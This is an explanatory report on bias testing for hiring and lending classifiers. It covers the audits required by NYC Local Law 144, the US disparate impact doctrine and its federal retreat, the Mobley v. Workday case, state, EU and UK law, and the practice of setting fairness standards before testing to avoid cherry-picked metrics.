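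New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law does not require any particular result, and the audit does not cover other protected attributes, such as age or disability.

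Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 44 reports published by November 2024, containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

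Employers that have not published an audit may not have broken New York City's Local Law 144. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer that gives its software no more weight than other factors, and does not let it overrule people, can lawfully publish nothing. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or in breach.

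The published audits were often poor tests. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had used invented data, in at least one case with scores from a random number generator, which reveals nothing about the hiring tool. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from many companies and includes little or none of its own. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this matters, suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and a further *x* applicants are of unknown group. The group's true selection rate then lies between

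*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

If a tool selects 100 of 200 women and half of the men, the two rates are equal. But if it also rejects 100 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them are women, the women's rate is 100/300, or 33%, which is two thirds of the men's rate. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers examined could fall below 0.8, a level that American agencies have generally treated as a warning sign. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios fell below that level.

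The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that conducts the audits the law requires, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

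The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Its position may change. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told companies that the agency had a more aggressive commissioner and more money and staff, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools.

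Testing practices are harder to measure where no law tells teams how to test. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on four AI projects, including facial recognition and a sign-language translator. They looked for bias, mostly with methods improvised for each project. They changed skin tones or lighting in images, generated artificial data for groups with too few examples, and adjusted the model after each round. The metrics they mentioned were mostly ordinary performance measures such as accuracy and precision, which can be high overall even when a model fails one group. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from the company's professional testers. The interviews lasted only 15 to 25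 minutes and covered a single company, so they are more useful for explaining why testing is haphazard than for estimating how often it is.

### Why teams skip the test

Several of the interviewees said they lacked data on the groups they wanted to check, as did South Wales Police and the New York auditors. A team that has never recorded race or sex cannot compare results by either unless it obtains or estimates the information. Privacy can be a good reason for not keeping such data, as it was for the police, but the judges in *Bridges* still expected the force to investigate by other means.

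Staff also often told de Souza Santos and colleagues that deadlines and pressure for quick results had kept them from examining bias in depth. Bias tests are easy to cut because their absence may go unnoticed for years, whereas clients usually notice a missing feature when they receive a product.

It is also often unclear who is responsible for the test. Interviewees at the South American company said the task was spread across data scientists, programmers, designers and testers, some of whom had no experience of testing AI. Earnest had a policy naming the person who should receive the certificates, but apparently nobody made sure they were written. ASTP found that 74% of hospitals made more than one person or body accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more errors, but each can also assume that another has checked for bias.

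Buying a classifier makes it easier to assume that someone else has tested it. Of hospitals with predictive models, 79% used some from their electronic records supplier. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own or had higher profit margins. Money and expertise probably explain part of this, since a hospital that can build a model can usually test one. Nong, quoted in the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief*, warned that a product bought "off the shelf" may not suit local patients. A vendor's test on other hospitals' patients might not reveal this.

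### The fear of creating evidence

Some companies may avoid testing, or avoid publishing the results, because a bad result could help someone sue them. Wright and colleagues suspected this in New York, where most of the audits they found looked favourable. They reasoned that employers were withholding the unfavourable ones, and wrote that lawyers might advise clients that ignoring Local Law 144 was less risky than giving evidence to plaintiffs. They inferred this from what employers had posted; lawyers had not told them so. It fits less well with a later, larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, in which 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so quite a few employers did publish unfavourable results.

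The companies have a reasonable case for not testing. A lawsuit is expensive even for an employer that can justify the difference between groups and wins. Once a company knows about a disparity, failing to correct it also looks worse than not having known. And in New York, publishing an audit invited scrutiny. The city and the Comptroller reviewed 32 companies because researchers had found their audits online. An employer that published nothing had little to fear from an agency that relied on complaints and seldom received them. The maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day would total $547,500 for a single violation that continued for a year, but that deters little if nobody is likely to impose it.

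As a compromise, lawyers suggest testing under legal privilege, which allows a client to keep confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of court. The company's lawyers commission the test, receive the results and advise on what to fix, so that the company can look for problems without producing evidence for a plaintiff. DLA Piper suggests a privileged review of existing New York audits, so that employers can find and correct gaps before the city finds them. The firm sells such advice, but the argument is sound within limits, because a company that can investigate in private has less reason to avoid investigating.

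Privilege, however, generally protects what a company and its lawyers tell each other, not the underlying facts, so an investigator who obtains the lending records can recalculate the disparity. An employer must still publish the summary that Local Law 144 requires. And a company that wants its testing to count in its favor will generally have to disclose the test. South Wales Police obtained the manufacturer's statement about its training data only after Bridges had sued, and the judges held this against the police.

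Not testing carries its own legal risk. Massachusetts alleged, among other things, that Earnest had not tested for discrimination. Gray and colleagues, who advise lenders, concluded from the case that their clients should keep testing for disparate impact even as the federal government retreats from enforcing it. Earnest must now test every year and, on request, give the state the data and documents it needs to check compliance.

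## What discrimination law requires of a classifier in 2026

American companies still have legal reasons to test a classifier for disparate impact, but fewer now come from the federal government. Since April 2025, federal agencies have abandoned or narrowed disparate-impact doctrine in employment, credit and federally funded programmes. But Congress has not changed the main employment statute, and rejected applicants can still sue under it. Several states have strengthened their own rules, and European and British courts apply a similar doctrine that puts more of the burden on the employer.

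### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

That statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prescribes how a plaintiff proves disparate impact. A claim that reaches trial has three steps:

1. *Disparity.* The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. *Legitimate need.* The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
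3. *Less discriminatory alternative.* If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

At step two, the employer must prove its justification. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required employers only to offer evidence of a justification and left workers to prove that it was inadequate. Congress restored the employer's burden of proof in 1991. It kept the Court's requirement that plaintiffs identify the practice responsible for the disparity rather than rely on the make-up of the workforce alone.

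Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a résumé screen passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. A rejected woman has to show that the screen caused the gap, which is easier with stored scores than with recruiters' unrecorded judgments. Title VII makes an exception when the parts of a hiring process can't be separated for analysis, and a court can then treat the whole process as one practice. An employer that mixes scores with undocumented overrides, as Massachusetts alleged Earnest did, might have to defend the whole process.

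At step two, the employer needs evidence about the job, for example that people with higher scores did better work once hired. Accurate predictions of callbacks are not enough, because they show only that the screen reproduces the recruiters' decisions. Federal guidelines from 1978 recognise three kinds of evidence: that scores correlate with job performance, that the test's content resembles the job (such as a typing test for a typist), and that the test measures a trait the job demands. Most machine-learned screens will need the first kind, because their features often have no obvious connection with the work.

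Now suppose the plaintiff's expert retrains the screen without two of its features. The new version passes 300 men and 255 women, but the correlation between scores and later performance falls from 0.31 to 0.30. Title VII does not specify whether that is close enough to count as equally effective. To run the comparison, the expert would need the training data and records of how the people hired had performed, which usually belong to the employer or its software supplier.

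### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

Title VII does not set a minimum size for a disparity. The figure American employers know best comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them jointly with the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An advisory panel in California had proposed the same figure a few years earlier. In the example, the screen passes 21% of women and 30% of men, a ratio of 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

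The rule helps agencies decide which cases deserve attention, but it does not determine who wins in court, so an employer can lose a case with a ratio of 0.85 or win one with a ratio of 0.75. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. The guidelines also lack the force of a statute. The EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

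The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines in two parts, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). One part would withdraw the interpretive provisions, including the advice on proving that a test is job related. The agency's timetable called for a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The other part, still at the proposal stage, would end the duty to keep the records needed to analyse selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review, where it remained in October. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

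Rescission would leave the three steps intact, because they are in the statute, and the other agencies could still apply the guidelines. Employers would lose some protection, since courts have long accepted the guidelines' methods as a way of proving business necessity but might not continue to do so.

### What the federal government has withdrawn

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Executive orders cannot amend statutes, so this order's effects depend on how much of the doctrine each agency controls.

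The order had the most effect where only agencies could enforce the disparate-impact doctrine. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, such as universities and hospitals. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs could not sue for disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the agencies that provide the money. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its own Title VI regulations.

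For lenders, the main change is a federal rule, published in April 2026 and in effect since 21 July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact liability. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A rejected borrower could therefore still argue that the Act does, though federal regulators are unlikely to make that argument on a borrower's behalf.

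The EEOC has withdrawn other guidance and may stop collecting some data. In July 2026 it voted to propose ending the annual reports in which employers summarise the race and sex of their staff (EEOC, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

### Does the doctrine push employers to discriminate?

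*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) makes the government's case most fully. It comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law. On 9 June the Office told the EEOC that its interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional. The Office reasons that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to pressure others into doing so. In its view, almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that might be liable for any such difference has an incentive to watch the racial results of its hiring and adjust them until they look safe. The Office argues that making decisions to change a racial result is itself discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a city discarded a promotion exam because of its racial results.

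The Office says that courts can uphold the statute, rather than strike it down, by using disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It narrows all three steps to fit that purpose.

| Step | Title VII | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes it | The plaintiff must also set out facts showing causation at the start of the case |
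| Legitimate need | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Selection procedures are presumed job related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones fail |
| Alternative | The plaintiff shows an equally effective practice that the employer refuses to adopt | The alternative must match the original on cost as well as results, and a reasonable dispute about either defeats the claim |

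On this reading, the employer in the example would almost certainly win. Imitating recruiters is a plausible way to screen résumés, and the slight drop in correlation would be enough reason to reject the alternative model.

The Office also objects to the pressure to test. It argues that because employers often cannot know whether a procedure has an adverse impact until they study it, the guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice. But it accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, so even an employer that agreed with the whole opinion would have reason to check its own statistics.

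Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July in a statement summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, whatever the motive. They say that the Office gives no evidence that the doctrine pushes employers into race-based decisions, and that it relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci*. They also object to the Office's use of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts, to narrow employment law.

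The former officials are especially worried that employers will take the opinion as permission to use AI screening tools without checking them against the job's requirements. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that a law written before anyone imagined a machine scoring résumés still sets the right test, which is whether the screen measures what the job requires.

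The former officials have the better argument about the text. Congress put the burden at step two on employers in 1991, and a presumption that their tests are job related shifts much of it back to plaintiffs. The Office's concern about incentives has more support. The Supreme Court warned in *Wards Cove*, and again in a 2015 housing case, that liability based on statistics alone could lead employers or developers to adopt quotas. In the 2015 case it kept the doctrine but required proof of causation and gave defendants room to explain their policies. The Court may now be willing to go further, since in *Callais* it limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

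### What plaintiffs can still use

The Office's opinion does not bind courts, as Husch Blackwell notes, and an employer that relies on it can still face a private lawsuit or a state investigation. The Office also says its opinion does not cover age discrimination, which has its own statute and a separate Supreme Court ruling allowing disparate impact claims. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly restricts selection criteria that screen out disabled people, which matters for personality tests like the one Kronos sold.

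In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The act covers home loans and renting, so a bank can face a federal disparate impact claim over its mortgage model, though perhaps no longer over its credit card model.

Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for agency investigations, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. The best-known lawsuit so far shows how hard it is for them to find out.

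### *Mobley v. Workday* and the liability of vendors

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that the discrimination statutes did not cover it because it was a software vendor.

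Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the traditional hiring function of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. This reasoning would not cover software that merely applied an employer's criteria by rote. Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Employers who did not know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was liable as their agent.

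The order settled only that the case could proceed. In May 2025 Lin let applicants over forty join it as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she ruled that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday bring an early appeal against the decision to allow their disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age claims are therefore the largest organised part of the case, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not apply to them.

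In June 2026, Lin also held that Workday could be directly liable under California's employment statute for what it did from its headquarters in the state, even if the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and use them as proxies for disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the ruling in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

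Obtaining evidence has been harder. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Workday said in June that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. Three weeks earlier, a magistrate judge had ruled that the company did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that the data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them for the purpose of legal advice and the company had not given them to any regulator. Mentioning the tests in public did not waive the privilege.

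The plaintiffs could run their own tests if they had the applicants' records, but the magistrate judge found that those records belonged to Workday's customers and that Workday had no right to demand them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce its own federal workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff and the reports might show whether it knew of any disparities. The EEOC now proposes to abolish those reports.

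On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives the company's arguments:

- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it.
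- Each customer chooses which features to switch on, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject.
- Applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point would seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case if it holds up, because it suggests that something other than the AI features caused the rejections. But it compares applicants' accounts of what happened to them, and an employer's rejection rate could differ greatly by age without any one applicant noticing. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. For now, a court may treat a vendor as an employer's agent, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

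### State law

State laws differ on whether a harmful effect is enough or a plaintiff must prove intent.

| State | Rules that apply to classifiers |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts | The attorney general applies existing discrimination and consumer protection law to algorithms, as in the Earnest case. |
| New Jersey | Rules adopted in December 2025 set out disparate impact under the state's discrimination statute and cover automated hiring tools. |
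| California | Since October 2025, employment regulations have covered automated decision systems and required employers to keep the related data for four years. |
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as proxies for protected groups. They must tell workers and applicants when they use AI in such decisions. |
| Texas | Since January 2026, a statute has forbidden developing or using AI with intent to discriminate. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent. |
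| Colorado | A 2024 statute required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and have revised it repeatedly. |

The Californian regulations come closest to rewarding a company for testing. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, including the quality, recency and results of the tests and the employer's response. Employers that keep their tests privileged, as Workday has, may lose that benefit.

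Texas is less of an exception than its AI statute suggests. Its older employment law still recognises disparate impact, so an employer could comply with the AI statute and still lose a hiring case. Colorado has changed the duties and dates in its law more than once, so anyone planning a product there should check the current text.

The federal government has also tried to discourage such laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It criticised Colorado's law by name, on the ground that the law might force models to give false results to avoid differences between groups. Like the order on disparate impact, this order cannot repeal a statute.

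### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

EU directives and the UK's Equality Act 2010 forbid indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. Neither sets a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. To justify a rule under EU law, the employer must show that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Under the British act, the rule must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A European or British employer therefore has to show that it needed the screen it used, which is difficult if a less harmful one would have done the job. In the United States, it is the plaintiff who must find a less discriminatory screen.

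The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants do not have to explain how the disadvantage arises. In that case, ethnic minority candidates had passed a civil service promotion test at about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The same reasoning would help an applicant rejected by a model that even its developers cannot explain.

Secrecy can also count against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's hiring file, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information may help establish a presumption of discrimination. The plaintiffs suing Workday could not rely on a comparable presumption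 when they failed to get the test data.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not anyone complains. It classifies most software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The supplier must manage risks, examine its training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Under strict conditions, the supplier may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which could help teams that lack the data to test for discrimination. An employer using the software must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the workers and applicants affected.

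These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even then, the AI Act will not set a maximum acceptable difference between groups. The directives on indirect discrimination already apply.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its public bodies have the equality duty that South Wales Police breached in *Bridges*.

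### One hiring model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a Californian company sells the résumé screen from the earlier example to a retailer in Los Angeles, a bank in Amsterdam and a public hospital trust in Manchester. The screen passes 30% of men and 21% of women at all three employers.

In Los Angeles, a rejected woman would have to show that the screen caused the gap. The retailer would then need evidence that the scores relate to the job, and she could respond by proposing a better alternative. Under the state's regulations, the court could also consider whether the retailer had tested the screen and what it did with the results. If the retailer let the software reject people, she could also sue the vendor.

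If the applicant showed facts suggesting indirect discrimination, the bank in Amsterdam would have to justify the screen. It would need to explain why it could not choose good staff with a screen that passed more women, and refusing to disclose anything about the model could strengthen her case. From December 2027, regulators could also ask the vendor how it had checked the training data for bias, and ask the bank who was overseeing the software, even if no applicant had complained.

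The trust in Manchester would have to justify the gap in much the same way. As a public body, it would also have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to find out how the screen affected women before using it.

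## Agreeing on a legal and ethical standard before testing

All three employers in the last example would have to investigate the gap between men and women. Because the law doesn't set the size of an acceptable gap, each employer has to decide that itself, as well as how much accuracy it will give up to narrow the gap. *Conscientious Classification* recommends making both decisions before anyone picks a metric or runs a test.

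According to the guide, the data scientist should start the discussion, and lead it if nobody else will. She should bring together managers, lawyers, ethics specialists and everyone else with a stake in the system. For a résumé screen, that includes the recruiters who will use the scores and ideally someone who can speak for applicants. They begin by stating their aims, which may conflict. Recruiters may want a short list quickly, while the lawyers want one they can defend in court. In the guide's account, firms care about easy implementation, speed and a low risk of failure as much as about accuracy. If nobody mentions these aims, an engineer may later reject a fairer model because it runs too slowly.

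A data scientist needs a specific aim to know what to predict. In the guide's policing example, "making neighbourhoods safe" is too vague, but reducing violent crime without hiring more police is specific enough. The group then agrees on one standard for each type of problem. A lender, for example, needs separate standards for approvals and interest rates, because gaps in yes-or-no decisions and gaps in prices call for different metrics and limits.

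### What to write down

*Conscientious Classification* calls for a definition of discrimination and its "allowable boundaries" but provides no template. A usable standard would cover at least these points. The sample entries are for the résumé screen that passed 30% of men and 21% of women.

- *Groups.* The team lists the groups it will compare, including combinations such as Black women, and says what it will do about groups too small to give a reliable figure.
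- *Decision.* It tests the screen's own choices, the recruiters' final choices or both.
- *Test data.* It names the applicants and the period, and how it will divide the records between training and testing.
- *Metric.* For a screen that passes or rejects people, this could be the adverse impact ratio.
- *Limit.* "A ratio below 0.90 is a failure."
- *Accepted justifications.* "We accept a driving licence as a requirement, because the job involves driving. We do not accept an unbroken work history."
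- *Performance loss.* "To narrow a gap, we will let the correlation between scores and later job performance fall from 0.31 to 0.29."
- *Response to a failure.* The standard names the person who must hold the screen back and sets a deadline for repairing it.

The entry on performance settles a question that Title VII leaves open. In the earlier example, a retrained screen passed 255 women instead of 210, and its correlation with job performance fell from 0.31 to 0.30. Under this standard the employer has to prefer the new version. The employer also has to keep working on that version, because its ratio is still only 0.85.

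The list of justifications can matter as much as the limit. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 men and 525 of the 1,000 women have a driving licence, and the screen passes 40% of licence holders of either sex and nobody else. It then passes the example's 300 men and 210 women, but the gap disappears when the tester compares only licence holders. The licence is a good justification if the job involves driving, but for a desk job it is hard to justify, like the diploma that the Duke Power Company required.

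Cathy O'Neil, Holli Sargeant and Jacob Appel built an auditing method on this idea in *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (2024). The auditor measures the raw difference between groups, then checks how much of it remains after accounting for factors that the regulator accepts as legitimate. When the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax tested the lender Upstart's model, it measured the raw difference without adjusting for creditworthiness, reasoning that a lender may be able to narrow a gap even when every factor behind it is legitimate. The two approaches can give opposite results for the same model, so the team has to choose between them in advance.

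### Running the meeting with an ethical matrix

O'Neil and the philosopher Hanna Gunn proposed a way to organise such a discussion in *Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix* (2020). They adapted it from a tool the bioethicist Ben Mepham devised for judging food technologies. The group draws a table with a row for each set of people the system affects and a column for each concern, then fills in the cells together and marks the most serious ones. A small matrix for the résumé screen might look like this.

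| | Wrong decisions | Unequal treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Good applicants lose an interview and never learn why | Women pass less often than men | The employer has to record or estimate their sex |
| Recruiters | They spend time on weak candidates | They have to defend a list they did not draw up | They may see details that should not influence them |
| Employer | It misses good staff | It risks lawsuits and bad publicity | It has to protect sensitive records |

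The top row contains a conflict because the employer needs to know applicants' sex to compare men and women, but applicants may not want to disclose it. The group might decide to keep that information in a separate file that only the testers can open, and write this into the standard. It might also mark the lower pass rate for women as serious and so agree on a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule.

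A matrix helps people notice conflicts but provides no rule for resolving them, so someone still has to decide which concern comes first. What the matrix covers also depends on who attends. A group without anyone who knows about mental illness could easily have approved the personality test that Kronos sold, because nobody would have thought to add a row for the people it might exclude.

### Why New Haven could not discard its exam results

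American employers should settle the standard early because the law gives them more freedom to change a test before people take it than afterwards. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The adverse impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. City rules allowed only the top scorers to compete for each vacancy, and all ten candidates eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant posts were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment.

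The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters who had sued. It held that an employer may not discard test results because of their racial pattern unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough by itself. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap, and the majority found neither. The firm that wrote the exams had based them on interviews with serving officers and their supervisors. But the Court also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

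If an employer runs its résumé screen on 2,000 applicants, tells 510 of them that they have an interview, and then cancels the list because too few of them are Black, it is in much the same position as New Haven. No applicant loses anything if the employer instead tests the screen on last year's applications and retrains it before launch.

Scholars disagree about the cases in between, where an employer revises a model that is already in use. Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards would raise the same legal problem as New Haven's decision, so designers should build in fairness from the start. The law professor Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that this reads too much into *Ricci*. New Haven had taken a benefit away from identifiable people who had studied for an announced exam.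 An employer that audits its model and changes it for future applicants takes no benefit away from anyone, so Kim saw no reason for *Ricci* to prohibit the change.

Kim's reading of *Ricci* fits the facts of the case better, since future applicants have no claim to be scored by last year's model. But the Office of Legal Counsel reads the case more broadly. An employer can lower its risk under either reading by agreeing on a standard before launch and recording its reasons for each later change.

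### Picking the test after seeing the results

Committing to a standard early also makes a discriminatory model less likely to pass by luck. Suppose such a model has a one-in-five chance of passing any particular test. A team that tries ten independent tests has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of at least one pass. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it rises with every test the team tries. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the dishonest version, in which a developer tries many metrics and reports only the favourable ones.

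A team can deceive itself in the same way without changing the metric. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four common types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software designed to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They repeated this with ten different random divisions of the data into training and test records. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, while the other three types averaged 9.0 to 10.6 points. But on one division, its gap was only 6.7 points, smaller than those of the other three on the same records. A team that happened to use that division, or went looking for it, would have chosen the type of model that was most discriminatory on average and had a test result to justify it. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, at 9.2 points, but its gap was only 0.8 points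 on its best division.

Black and colleagues compare this to "p-hacking", in which researchers analyse data in different ways until something looks statistically significant. They recommend that teams register their intended tests in advance and record every analysis they run, as medical and social scientists already do.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, show how much discretion a team has in testing even with one finished model and one metric. They used American census data to predict who had public health insurance, and built 61,440 models, one for every combination of nine ordinary design choices. They measured the racial gap in each model's error rates on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1, and calculated it in 28 ways by combining three testing choices. They either compared white people with all minorities combined or took the largest gap between any two racial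 groups, included or excluded certain groups, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles County or US citizens only.

For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full data with every group counted separately, and a perfect 0 under another of the 28 methods. Much of this range probably comes from tiny groups. The two smallest made up about 0.3% of the data, and in a group of three people a single mistake can change an error rate by 33 percentage points or more. A company whose groups were large would have less scope to choose a method that gave it a favourable score. Neither experiment measures how often companies do this, but the choices that Simson and colleagues varied look routine, and a standard that specifies only a metric and a limit settles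 none of them.

### How long to search for a better model

When a model fails, the team has to look for a less discriminatory alternative, and the standard should specify how thorough that search must be. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that one almost always exists. They base this on model multiplicity, which means that many different models can predict an outcome about equally well but may differ in which people they reject. Most of Simson and colleagues' models, for example, performed similarly, while their racial gaps ranged across the whole scale. But developers who look only at accuracy are unlikely to find the fairer models.

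Black and colleagues therefore propose a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models before deployment in employment, housing and credit. Under current doctrine, the rejected applicant has to find the alternative, usually without the data or computing power to do so. Black and colleagues want a company that defends a model with a disparate impact to show that it made a reasonable search, and they want new AI regulation to require one. When they wrote, no court had considered whether companies have this duty. The federal government has since moved away from imposing it.

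Lenders object that such a duty has no clear stopping point, because the next model might always be a little better. Regulators gave them little help. The US housing department said in 2020 that a firm need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost was not enough reason to reject one.

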